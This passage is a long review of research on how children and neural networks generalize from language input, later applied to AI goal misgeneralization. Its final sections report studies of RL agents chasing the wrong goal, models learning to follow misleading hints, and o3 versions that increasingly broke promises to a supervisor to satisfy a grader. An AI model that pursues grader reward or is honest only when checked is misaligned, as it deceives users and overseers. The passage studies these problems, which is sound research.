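To form a question from "The man who did read the book will leave," moving the first auxiliary gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?", which is ungrammatical. Moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Will the man who did read the book leave?" To follow the correct rule, a child has to treat "the man who did read the book" as a single unit, however long it is. Speakers sometimes mark the edges of such units with their voices, but Crain and Nakayama (1987) note in *Structure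 Dependence in Grammar Formation* that listeners seem to make little use of these cues.

### What children say

Crain and Nakayama got thirty children aged three to five to ask questions of this kind. They concluded that children "unerringly hypothesize structure-dependent rules", which supported Chomsky. In another experiment, the children's rules didn't depend on what the nouns meant, which suggested that the children weren't just extending a pattern based on meaning.

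The children got many of the questions wrong, so "unerringly" describes the kind of rule they seemed to be using. Yang and colleagues report that the younger children, up to about four and a half, were right 38% of the time and the older ones 80%. A typical mistake was to say the auxiliary twice, as in "Will the man who did read the book will leave?" A child who says this has moved the correct word but also kept it in its old place. Mistakes that fit the word-order rule were very rare.

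This is good evidence that children don't follow the word-order rule, but weaker evidence that they know the structural one. Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, point out that simple neural networks also avoid errors such as "Is the boy who smoking is crazy?" They do this by tracking which words tend to occur together, and people almost never say "who smoking". A child could avoid the error for the same reason. Learning also takes longer than the classic account suggests, since children of six and seven still got only about 65% of such questions right in the 2008 research.

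### How rare the deciding sentences are

A child who heard enough questions like "Will the man who did read the book leave?" could learn from them. In 2002, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued that such sentences aren't as rare as linguists had assumed. They found examples in the *Wall Street Journal*, in literature and, arguably, in speech to children. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang, the linguist who tested transitional probabilities on real speech, replied the same year that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of those children hear. They considered this too few to learn from.

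Other estimates vary enormously. Brian MacWhinney searched about three million utterances to children and found one example. Yang and colleagues removed 0.22% of the sentences in their collection of child-friendly text as possible examples. Part of the difference comes from what researchers count as an example. "How could anyone that was awake not hear that?" is also evidence for the structural rule, because "could" has moved past "was", but it isn't a yes/no question. The collection used by Yang and colleagues also included books and film subtitles, and they chose to remove some sentences that weren't real examples rather than risk missing any that were.

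Ten million words of this kind of language contain about 1.4 million sentences. If 0.22% of those sentences are possible examples, a child would hear around 3,000 of them. At MacWhinney's rate, she would probably hear none. Even 3,000 might be too few if she treated them as slips of the tongue, while a few dozen might be plenty if she already suspected the structural rule. So counting sentences can't settle the argument without some idea of how the child learns.

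### How children could learn without them

Some empiricists, who think general learning abilities are enough to learn grammar, propose that children combine patterns they already know. Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery (2020), in *Teaching the unlearnable*, give the example "Is the crocodile who's hot eating?" A child has heard many questions like "Is the bird cleaning?" and has learned the pattern "Is [thing] [action]ing?" She has also learned to say "the cow who's small". Since "the crocodile who's hot" names a thing, she can put the whole phrase in the [thing] slot without having to consider which auxiliary to move.

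Both patterns occur in speech to children. In recordings of twelve two- and three-year-olds, the researchers found about 1,300 questions with the first pattern. Phrases like "the one that's lying down" were much rarer. The researchers found 17 examples of the exact forms they searched for, though children also hear many similar phrases.

They then tried to teach the combination to 122 children between four and six. For five days, the children played bingo with a talking toy dog and practiced simple questions. Half also practiced phrases like "the bird who's sad", while the others practiced "the sad bird". The two groups did equally well overall on questions that combined the patterns, though the "bird who's sad" group repeated the auxiliary less often and did better on the first question of the test. Many of the children seem to have known the construction already, and the study had only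 a 50% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so its result is little evidence either way. The proposal remains plausible but mostly untested.

Children could also get indirect evidence about structure from which words tend to occur together. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, studied subject-verb agreement, which is why we say "the dogs in the park bark" and not "barks". In most sentences the subject is also the nearest noun, so a learner could think that the verb agrees with either one. But "dog" occurs with "bark" much more often than "park" or "couch" does, so a child who hears "the dog on the couch barks" could guess that "barks" belongs with "dog". After many such guesses, she might notice that verbs agree with their subjects in general.

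To test this, Hobbs and McCoy trained small transformers on 12,000 invented sentences in which the nouns were either all singular or all plural, so both rules always fit. They varied how strongly each verb favored certain subjects, using the formula

f(r) = K / r^α

Here f(r) is the probability of a verb's r-th most common subject, and K makes the probabilities add up to 1. When α is 0, all 30 possible subjects are equally likely. When α is 1.4, the most common subject occurs about 40% of the time and the next about 15%.

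The networks reliably learned the correct rule when α was about 1.4. At very low values, the pairings did not indicate which noun mattered, and at very high values, the networks could memorize the few pairs they saw. Speech to children seems to fall in the helpful range. The experiment shows that a learner can choose a structural rule without hearing any sentence that rules out the alternative. But the invented language was tiny, and agreement may be easier to learn this way than questions, because a subject and its verb are closely connected in meaning, while almost any subject can go with "will" or "did".

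### Networks that learn the wrong rule

A more direct test is to train a network on what children hear and see which rule it learns. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues did this in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) with 9.6 million words of speech to children in North America, using most of it for training and the rest for checks. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory.

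In their first experiment, the networks learned only to predict the next word. The researchers then took sentences such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" and made six questions from each, by copying either auxiliary to the front and deleting one or neither of the originals. The networks most often gave the highest probability to questions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which should begin with "Did". More than 70% of the time, they gave the highest probability to a question formed by a rule that depended at least partly on word order.

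In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions from real conversations, then tested them on turning new statements into questions. On ordinary statements, the networks chose the correct first word almost every time. When the word-order rule and the structural rule gave different answers, the networks followed word order more often. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they followed neither rule and favored a particular word. First training them to predict the next word helped the LSTMs slightly and made the transformers worse.

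Yedetore and colleagues conclude that learners need more than a good grasp of the patterns in speech to children to generalize as children do. Their results support this, since the networks were excellent at familiar questions. The researchers also think it more likely that a learner needs a specific bias toward structure, because these two kinds of network are among the best general-purpose learners of text available. This second conclusion is less certain, because the networks had only the words, whereas a child also has tone of voice, the situation and some idea of what the speaker means. The amount of text used to train them was also near the low end of what a three-year-old has heard.

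### The February 2026 benchmark

Yang and colleagues tested whether the problem goes beyond questions. Their benchmark covers four parts of English grammar that linguists often use to argue for inborn knowledge. Each item is a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes if it finds the grammatical sentence more probable. Guessing would give 50%. There are 4,500 pairs in all, including these:

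- **Questions:** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is correct, but "Did the man who read the book will leave?" isn't.
- **Islands,** phrases that a question word can't be moved out of: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is correct, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" isn't.
- **Reflexives:** "The boy said the girl likes herself" is correct, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" isn't.
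- **"Wanna":** "When do you wanna laugh?" is correct, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" isn't, even though people can say "Who do you want to laugh?"

The training sets contained 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In the three smaller sets, about three quarters of the words came from transcribed speech and subtitles, and the rest from sources such as children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles. Ten million words is at the low end of what a child hears by age five, and 50 million is near the high end.

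The researchers also removed direct evidence from some training sets. They took out every question whose subject contained a clause like "who did read the book", and every sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word like "herself". They then checked 1,000 remaining suspicious sentences of each kind by hand. None of the questions provided direct evidence, and only six of the sentences with reflexives did.

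The table gives the percentage of pairs that models got right. The direct evidence is in the set of 100 million words but not in the sets of 10 and 50 million. The 5-gram model is a much simpler program that predicts each word from only the four words before it.

| | 5-gram, 10 million words | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60.7 | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 |
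| Islands | 58.3 | 68.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 |
| Reflexives | 45.3 | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.4 | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 |

The transformers did better than chance in all four areas after training on 10 million words without direct evidence. Yang and colleagues take this as a challenge to the claim that only inborn grammar can explain how children generalize. The evidence is fairly good for islands, because the transformers clearly beat the 5-gram model and kept improving with more text.

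On questions, the 5-gram model did better than the transformers, even though it can't represent the structure of a long sentence. A score of 55.7% therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the structural rule, since local word patterns can produce a higher one. The transformers also got no better at questions with ten times as much text. On "wanna", the 5-gram model did about as well as the transformers at 10 million words, so the transformers' early success may also come from local patterns.

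Some failures also don't show up in the averages. After training on 10 million words, the transformers got 94% of the pairs right for one type of island but only 37% for another. They were slightly worse than chance on reflexive sentences such as "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where the model has to connect "himself" with "dad" rather than "girl".

Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference. For questions, transformers trained on 10 million words scored 55.0% with it and 55.7% without it. One explanation is that models learn from related sentences and don't need the direct evidence. For questions, however, the models more likely didn't learn the rule in either case.

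Yang and colleagues compare these results with earlier studies of children. On reflexives, children improved from 57.5% at about four to 89.4% at six, while the transformers reached only 73.1% after 100 million words. On one type of island, children went from 55.3% at three to four to 92.5% a year later. Individual scores aren't comparable, because the children had to act out sentences or produce answers, while the transformers were scored by comparing two probabilities. A child's 38% on questions, for example, isn't below chance, because the child could have given any answer. But the children improved much faster than the transformers as they heard more, similar to what Frank found with words.

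Much larger models do far better. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which sentence in each pair was grammatical, it was right more than 90% of the time on every type of sentence. General-purpose networks can therefore learn these distinctions from enough text, so the remaining disagreement is about whether the amount a child hears would be enough.

### Adding biases to the models

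If children learn faster than models because they have helpful biases, giving models similar biases might help them learn as fast. Yang and colleagues tried three such biases in a small transformer trained on 10 million words.

In one version, the researchers first trained the model briefly on an artificial language of matching brackets, to get it used to patterns inside other patterns. In another, they used diagrams of each sentence's grammar to guide which words the model connected. This gave the model a lot of help, since a separate program had already worked out the grammar.

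The last bias imitated a young child's limited memory. When a transformer processes a word, it gives each earlier word a score for how much attention to pay to it. The researchers lowered that score for distant words:

new score = ordinary score − rᵗ × d

Here d is how many words back the earlier word is, t is the number of passes the model has already made through the text, and r was 0.6. A word five places back starts with a penalty of 5, but after ten passes the penalty is only about 0.03. The model therefore learns from nearby words first and gradually from whole sentences. Some psychologists think children's short memories help them similarly, by keeping them from being confused by complicated sentences.

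The grammar diagrams and the memory limit improved scores on broader tests of grammar, but the benefits were smaller and less consistent in the four difficult areas. The grammar diagrams helped with questions and reflexives but not with islands, where combining the brackets with the memory limit worked best. Children may therefore need several biases, or one that nobody has built into a model yet. The experiments tested only one version of each idea, on one small model, so they don't rule out the ideas themselves.

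### The BabyLM competitions

In the BabyLM competitions, which began in 2023, researchers try to train the best language models they can on 10 million or 100 million words. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences covering many ordinary features of English, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". According to a September 2026 review of the results by Bazin and colleagues, the best models get 81% right after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers nearly 90% of the time.

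Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) organized the first competition and describe it in *Bigger is not always better*. They say it showed that models can learn robust generalizations from an amount of text comparable to the language a person encounters, but not yet by methods a child could plausibly use. The most successful models fill in missing words using the words before and after them, while a listener hears a sentence in order. Only about a tenth of the text used to train the winner of the second competition was speech to children.

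Another test in the competition measures how models generalize when their training examples fit two rules. One rule might depend on whether "the" comes before "a", and the other on whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Most entries preferred the surface rule, which in this example is the one about word order. This agrees with the results on questions and suggests that a model can score well on ordinary grammar without favoring structural rules.

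Bazin and colleagues also found that replacing speech to children with other text made little consistent difference. In one study, models trained on 4.3 million words did equally well on BLiMP whether the words came from speech to children or from Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues found that child-friendly text helped with "wanna", which rarely appears in Wikipedia, but transformers trained on Wikipedia did better on questions at every size. Bazin and colleagues suggest that models and children must learn differently, since a good model of a child should respond to the kind of language a child hears. They may be right, but it is unclear how much being spoken to matters even for children, since Tsimane children in Bolivia are rarely spoken to and still learn to talk.

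### Sentences that defeat larger models

Lan, Chemla and Katzir looked at rarer constructions. English speakers can say "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon", meaning that John met someone and will annoy the same person. They can't say "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon", because "who" has to fill a gap in both halves of the sentence. A related construction is "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", where talking to a person will annoy that same person.

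The researchers tested seven models, the smallest trained on about ten months' worth of a child's language and the largest on more than 36,000 years' worth. They first checked whether each model gave "soon" a higher probability than "you" after "annoy". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did so in 71.6% of the sentences with "and", but no other model exceeded about 30%. On the related construction, even GPT-3 reached only 40.9%.

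A model might do badly on this test just because "you" is such a common word. To allow for this, the researchers measured how strongly each model preferred "soon":

Δ = surprise at "you" − surprise at "soon"

They then compared Δ after "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy" with Δ after "I know that John met Bob recently and is going to annoy". A model passed if Δ was higher in the sentence with "who", even if it preferred "you" in both. GPT-3 and the model trained on the most text now did well. Models trained on a more realistic amount of text still did much worse.

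These failures could mean that the input was too poor or that the models were bad learners. To find out which, Lan and colleagues added 200 examples of the two constructions to a Wikipedia training set equivalent to about eight years of a child's language. They retrained a transformer on it and tested it on more complicated sentences. On the easier test, the transformer's score rose from 56.7% to 97.2% for the sentences with "and", and from 14.4% to 65.5% for the related construction.

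This is the best evidence here that a model failed partly because its text lacked the right examples. Lan and colleagues think it supports the argument for inborn knowledge, but they call the conclusion tentative because they retrained only one model once. The result also shows that 200 sentences among tens of millions of words can make this much difference to a network, so a child might also manage with few examples, provided she hears any. A better learner might also learn from other, less obvious evidence.

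### What a model's success or failure can show

When a model learns a grammatical rule from realistic input, the rule can be learned from that input by at least one learner. Wilcox and colleagues call this an existence proof. It is evidence against the claim that the input is too poor to learn the rule from, as long as the model had no important advantage over a child. It doesn't show that children learn the rule in the same way.

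Language models can have advantages over children that are easy to miss. Many models go through the same text several times. About a tenth of the 10-million-word set used by Yang and colleagues consists of short stories written by AI, so it may reflect patterns that a larger model learned from far more text. Internet text can also include linguistics articles that discuss the sentences used to test models' grammar and explain which ones are wrong.

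A network's failure to learn a rule is weaker evidence about the input than a success, because another learner might have succeeded with the same input. Even the same kind of network can behave differently if it is trained differently. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which networks got better at structural rules when they were trained for much longer or also learned what the sentences meant, though most of these studies used artificial language. But failure does show that a particular model doesn't learn from text as a child learns from experience, and the networks that Yedetore and colleagues trained are clearly not good models of a three-year-old.

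Bazin and colleagues conclude that research with small models has neither refuted nor proved the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. That seems fair, because models have learned a surprising amount of ordinary grammar from child-sized text, which makes it hard to defend the broadest claims that children could learn little from their input. But no network in these experiments convincingly learned the structural rule for questions from such text. Children seem to have some advantage, which could be an inborn bias toward structure, a better general way of learning, or the help they get from the world around them.

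### Why this settles little about values

Grammar is unusually well suited to learning by prediction, because the people a child listens to follow its rules nearly all the time. A learner that predicts their speech well will mostly speak correctly too. People follow a shared standard of honesty much less consistently. They lie, keep promises, excuse their own lies and condemn other people's, and a model could predict all of this well without being honest.

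The correct generalization is also much easier to identify in grammar than in ethics. English speakers agree that "Did the man who read the book will leave?" is wrong, even if they have never heard it, but they often disagree about whether a white lie is acceptable or how much someone owes a stranger. A child also rarely gains anything by breaking a rule of grammar she knows, whereas she may avoid punishment by lying.

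If empiricists are right about grammar, it is more plausible that a model can learn moral concepts from ordinary text, but that wouldn't show that the model cares about them. If Chomsky is right, children have an inborn bias toward certain kinds of sentences, which is almost no evidence about whether they also have one toward kindness. People make arguments of the same form about AI goals and children's morality, but those arguments need their own evidence.

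## How a learner decides how far to generalize

A child who has heard only short questions can't tell whether English speakers form them by moving the first auxiliary or the one in the main clause. Many people who worry about AI think that training leaves a model's goals open in the same way. Suppose a company trains a model to answer customers' questions and rewards it whenever a reviewer judges an answer honest. The model could learn to tell the truth, to tell the truth only about what reviewers can check, or to write whatever reviewers approve of. As long as the reviewers catch every lie, all three goals lead to the same answers and the same rewards. They lead to different answers later, for instance when a customer asks about a fault that only the company knows about.

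Any finite set of examples fits many rules or goals. Which one a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias as well as on how varied the examples are. If a model's bias differs from a child's, the two could behave alike while learning but differently afterwards.

The argument's starting point is hard to dispute, but it also applies to people. Every child's lessons about honesty fit the rule "be honest until you turn thirty", yet hardly anyone learns that rule. The argument is worrying only if children's and models' biases differ in cases that matter, and if developers can't choose examples that rule out the goals they don't want. The evidence on both points comes mostly from studies of babies listening to nonsense words and of fairly simple AI systems.

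### Four words that fit two rules

In *Decisions, decisions*, Gerken (2005) tested what nine-month-olds do when a list of words fits more than one rule. One group heard "leledi", "wiwije", "jijili" and "dedewe", which share only the pattern AAB, a repeated syllable followed by a different one. The other group heard "leledi", "wiwidi", "jijidi" and "dededi", which have the same pattern but also all end in "di". Half the babies in each group heard ABA versions instead, such as "ledile". After two minutes, all 32 babies heard new words in both patterns, such as "kokoba" (AAB) and "bakoba" (ABA).

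The babies who had heard the varied list listened to words with the familiar pattern for 13.51 seconds on average and to the others for 10.14 seconds. Those who had heard the "di" list listened for 10.74 and 10.18 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To check whether the second group had learned nothing, Gerken played the "di" list to 16 more babies and tested them on new words that also contained "di", such as "kokodi" and "kodiko". These babies listened for 9.33 seconds to words that matched the pattern they had heard and 6.25 seconds to words that didn't. They had learned something from the list, but what they learned apparently applied only to words with "di" in the right place.

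The design is neat, but the statistics are rather weak. Gerken left out 23 other babies because they didn't listen for long enough. The direct comparison between the two groups in the first experiment wasn't significant (p = 0.11), so the case for variety depends on one group passing the test while the other failed. The ManyBabies laboratories later tested 650 babies and failed to find the kind of result seen in the group that passed. Gerken's own pilot tests with seven-month-olds hadn't reproduced Marcus's original result either.

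In their review, Aslin and Saffran report that infants, older children, and adults tend to generalize narrowly from very few examples of a pattern and more broadly from many different ones. In a later experiment, three counterexamples among the last five words of a narrow list were enough for infants to make the broader generalization. A control condition ruled out the possibility that they had learned only from those last five words. Gerken and Bollt (2008), in *Three Exemplars Allow at Least Some Linguistic Generalizations*, found that three examples were enough for infants to generalize some stress patterns.

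More examples don't always help a learner find the right rule. In earlier work, 11-month-olds learned a rule about the consonants in a word from four examples. *Infant Learning is Influenced by Local Spurious Generalizations* (2016) reports a study in which infants heard 24 different words in random order. A few of the words happened to share another feature, such as containing both "p" and "t", and the infants showed no sign of learning the rule. Varied examples help when they break up misleading patterns, but a random list can also create new ones.

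### The size principle

A baby who has heard only words ending in "di" has not been told that other endings are wrong. Gerken suggests that the baby might still sense that an AAB rule would be very unlikely to produce four words in a row with the same ending. Psychologists call the general version of this idea the size principle, and have used it to explain how people learn word meanings and moral rules.

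Suppose a learner is comparing possible rules, and each rule h covers |h| cases. If someone picks examples at random from the cases the true rule covers, the probability of getting a particular series of n examples is

P(examples | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

as long as h covers all of them, and zero otherwise. A rule that covers fewer cases gives each of them a higher probability, so examples that fit both a narrow and a broad rule count in favor of the narrow one.

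Suppose the narrow rule covers 10 cases and the broad rule covers 100. The chance of any three particular examples is 1 in 1,000 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000,000 under the broad one, so three examples that fit both rules favor the narrow rule by 1,000 to 1. If the learner initially thought the broad rule was 20 times as likely, perhaps because it is simpler, the odds are now 1,000 divided by 20, or 50 to 1, for the narrow rule. But a single example outside the narrow rule would still eliminate it.

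The same arithmetic suggests a different reading of Gerken's second experiment. Babies who heard the AAB words with "di" heard only five different syllables. These can form 20 AAB words and 25 words that end in "di", so the size principle hardly favors either rule. But only four words both repeat a syllable and end in "di", and the babies heard all four. The size principle favors this combined rule over the AAB rule by (20/4)⁴, or 625 to 1. Gerken concluded that the babies had learned only where "di" goes. They might instead have learned the combined rule, which also distinguishes "kokodi" from "kodiko", because the first has both features and the second has neither.

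The formula also assumes that somebody chose the examples because they fit the rule. In 2010, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz showed that infants generalize more broadly when examples seem to have been drawn by chance than when they seem to have been chosen on purpose. Infants of about 15 months watched an experimenter take three blue balls out of a box and squeeze each one to make it squeak. When the box held mostly blue balls, the infants tended to expect a yellow ball to squeak too, and squeezed it. When the box held mostly yellow balls, they were less likely to try. If only a quarter of the balls are blue, the chance of drawing three blue ones at random is about 1 in 64, so the experimenter had probably picked them on purpose.

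Their behavior makes sense, because accidental examples don't favor a narrow rule. If the balls fall out at random and all happen to be blue, that is equally likely whether every ball squeaks or only the blue ones do, so the learner's odds for the broad rule would stay at 20 to 1.

Pretraining has something like the size principle built in. A model that spreads its predictions evenly over 100 possible continuations has a loss of log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, when one of them occurs. If it spreads them evenly over the right 10, its loss is only about 3.32 bits. Over three examples, the narrower prediction lowers the total loss by about 10 bits, which corresponds to the same factor of 1,000. Training to predict text therefore pushes a model toward the narrowest prediction that still covers its training text.

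Reinforcement learning gives no such advantage to narrow rules. A grader scores the answers the model gives, so if someone can always check, the model earns the same reward for following "always tell the truth" as for following "tell the truth when someone can check". The best-understood account of how infants narrow down their options therefore has no direct counterpart in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that people most often compare with praise and scolding.

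### Going right or getting the coin

The standard example of a machine that learned the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end. The agents still avoided obstacles well, so they had kept their skill but were pursuing something other than the coin.

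The researchers also varied the coin's position in some of the training levels. The more often they moved it, the less often the agents ignored it in testing. This is like giving babies words with different endings, and it worked for a similar reason. Once the coin was not always at the right-hand end in training, running right earned less reward.

Before anyone moved the coin, both goals earned the same reward, so the agents' preference for going right must have come from their inductive bias. A plausible explanation is that going right is simpler than recognizing a coin and finding a way to it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) presents a theory in which agents first learn simple strategies that score poorly, then complicated ones that score better. The paper reports such stages in a small grid world. In CoinRun the simple strategy already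 scored well, so training put little pressure on the agents to learn a more complicated one.

Another possibility is that agents rely on whichever features stand out. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as one influence on how the agents generalized. This matters for the comparison with children because a feature that stands out to a person may not be salient for a network.

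Language models can also pick up a habit that happens to go along with reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The model earned a reward for the correct answer, whether or not that answer matched the hint. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%, and then tested the resulting models on 512 questions with wrong hints.

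Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time learned to follow almost every wrong hint. This happened even at 50%, where half the training questions contradicted the rule "follow the hint". By contrast, three counterexamples were enough for infants to abandon a narrow rule. The difference probably comes from the reward. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so following a hint that is right 50% of the time doubles its accuracy. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever gets more reward than the model's other current answers, even if it doesn't fit all the examples.

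Soubki and colleagues describe this with an equation that the biologist George Price developed for natural selection:

change in the trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an answer has the trait (in this case, following the hint) and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is their covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait gain probability. Suppose 40% of a model's answers follow the hint and a training step makes each of those answers 10% more likely. Then 44% of its answers will follow the hint, and the covariance is 0.04. Training can make the trait more common even if the reward doesn't depend on it, as long as the trait tends to occur with correct answers.

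The equation closely matched what happened to the small model. But it is nearly true by definition, so it describes how a trait spreads and doesn't identify which traits will go along with reward in a large model. It also implies that a trait absent from all of a model's answers can't become more common this way. This limit gives little reassurance about lying, because a model trained on human text can produce plenty of lies.

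### When varied training favors seeking reward

If moving the coin fixed the problem in CoinRun, developers might hope to fix other bad goals by training on many kinds of tasks. This should work for shortcuts that are rewarded in only a few tasks. But it could also make a model more likely to work out what the grader rewards and do that.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, proposes that variety is one such pressure. It hypothesizes that reward-seeking becomes more likely as developers train a model in more kinds of environments, where an environment is a type of task with its own way of scoring answers.

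The reason is mostly how much practice the model gets. Suppose a company can run 10,000 training attempts. If it runs them all in one environment, the model can get very good at a trick that works only there. If it spreads them over 1,000 environments, the model gets about 10 attempts to practice each local trick. But it could use all 10,000 to practice working out what the grader will check, provided that what it learns about graders in one environment helps it in the others.

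The essay models this competition with simple mathematics. In each attempt, the learner either reasons about reward or relies on what it knows about the task. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, and each improves with use. In the simulations, adding environments could make reward-seeking win even if the learner rarely thought about reward at the start, though more environments were needed when such thoughts were rarer. This result depended on reward-seeking having some advantage in skill on average and transferring between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do.

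Those conditions might not hold. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that learning to do a task well doesn't help a learner that is also thinking about reward. One reader objected that reward-seeking might only add extra work. A model that seeks a high grade for a computer program still has to write a working program, and could put the effort into programming instead. The objection is strongest when graders are accurate. If a grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit, thinking about the grader earns reward that skill alone doesn't.

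*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of the tendency in a large model. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then put both copies in a situation where the model had promised a supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

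The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents instead set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed much less. This makes it unlikely that later versions were just more responsive to the documents in general.

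This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more inclined to pursue what graders reward, at least in such tests. It doesn't show that the variety of the training was responsible, since the researchers compared stages of one run rather than runs with more and less varied tasks. The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. That was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that every model trained by reinforcement learning will behave this way.

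Reward-seeking is harder to train away than a game-playing model's habit of running right instead of going for the coin. Developers can correct that habit by moving the coin away from the end of the level, but they can't build a training task in which pleasing the grader earns a low score. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that does what its developers intend and a model that seeks reward can score equally well on every task, no matter how many tasks there are. If they do, the training examples can't determine which of the two the learner becomes, so the outcome depends on its inductive bias. More accurate graders would still help, because they would remove the cases where seeking reward scores higher than doing what the developers intended.

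Parents face a version of this problem. A girl who only wants her parents' approval will share her toys, tell the truth and comfort her brother whenever they are watching, and giving her more varied lessons won't show them that approval is all she wants. But a sibling's smile may be rewarding in itself, and children have many experiences with each other that no adult judges, whereas a language model in reinforcement learning gets reward only from its grader.

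### Sensitive to variety in the same way

Infants and AI systems both tend to generalize more broadly from varied examples. This is weak evidence that they learn alike, because almost any competent learner would do the same. Even the size principle, which specifies exactly how much each example should count, allows very different conclusions.

A second learner might consider the same two rules, covering 10 and 100 cases, but start out thinking the broad rule 10,000 times as likely as the narrow one, where the first learner thought it 20 times as likely. After the same three examples, the first learner favors the narrow rule by 50 to 1 and the second favors the broad rule by 10 to 1. The examples shifted the odds toward the narrow rule by a factor of 1,000 for both learners, so a researcher who measured only that shift would find them identical. Two more examples would lead the second learner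 to favor the narrow rule too, but only because the rules differ in size. If the examples favored neither rule, the learners would continue to disagree no matter how many they saw.

Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, compared biases directly by teaching the same made-up categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to an image-recognition neural network. In each round, they showed six pairs of objects and said which objects belonged to the category, such as "modis", for one, three or all six pairs. An object's size, shape or surface pattern determined whether it was a modi. The learners then had to pick out the modis among new objects. The table gives the percentage correct in the easier version, in which contrasting objects differed only in the feature that mattered.

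| Feature that defined the category | Children, one pair labeled | Network, one pair labeled | Children, six pairs labeled | Network, six pairs labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 69 | 91 | 100 | 90 |
| Shape | 100 | 53 | 96 | 80 |
| Pattern | 100 | 68 | 100 | 90 |

With one labeled pair, the children had no trouble with shape and some trouble with size, while the network was good at size and close to guessing on shape. The difference was greater in a harder version, where contrasting objects also differed in other ways. Even with all six pairs labeled, the children got only 48% right when the category depended on size, while the network got everything right. Extra labels made no reliable difference to the children overall but generally helped the network.

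The comparison is uneven because the network went through its examples 200 times, while the children had spent at least five years looking at objects whose names mostly depend on shape. The children may therefore have learned their bias rather than been born with it. Aslin and Saffran mention a related effect in infants, who can learn a difficult pattern after hearing a similar one in an easier setting. If biases can come from experience, a language model might learn some of ours from human text, which this network was not trained on.

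So far, the evidence on how far language models generalize is mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave children, adults and language models puzzles such as "a b is to a c as j k is to what?", then similar puzzles in the Greek alphabet and with a list of symbols. The children and adults easily carried over what they knew, but the models didn't. Newer models may well do better, so this is stronger evidence about the models tested than about language models in general. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can also sometimes change a model's behavior very broadly, so models don't always generalize too narrowly.

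Developers could also deliberately give a model human biases. The small experiment by Wynn and colleagues can be read as a test of this idea. Their program did better on moral choices when its measure of similarity between actions was closer to people's, and that measure acted as its inductive bias. Muttenthaler and colleagues later trained vision models on human judgments of similarity, and their results suggest that human biases can help with object recognition too.

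Both results concern how far a learner extends a lesson to similar cases. A human sense of similarity would help a model recognize that reading someone's letters is a lot like reading her diary. It would have less effect on whether the model cares about her privacy or about the reviewer's opinion, because either goal would lead to the same behavior with both the diary and the letters. That question couldn't arise for Wynn's program, because its only aim was to earn a reward that came directly from people's ratings.

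## Whether learning needs a body and other people

A five-year-old who sorts objects by shape has spent years picking things up, dropping them and hearing people name them. A language model has done none of this, and some people think this alone makes it a poor comparison with a child. They often appeal to embodied cognition, a family of views that hold that thinking depends on a body that senses, acts and has needs.

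People tend to conflate three claims: that words get their meaning from sensing and acting, that learning requires acting for oneself and dealing with other people, and that nothing can matter to a learner without bodily needs. One of these can be true while another is false. A model might know what "blue" means without having seen anything, and it might hold a good conversation without caring what happens to the other person.

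### Learning words from one child's view

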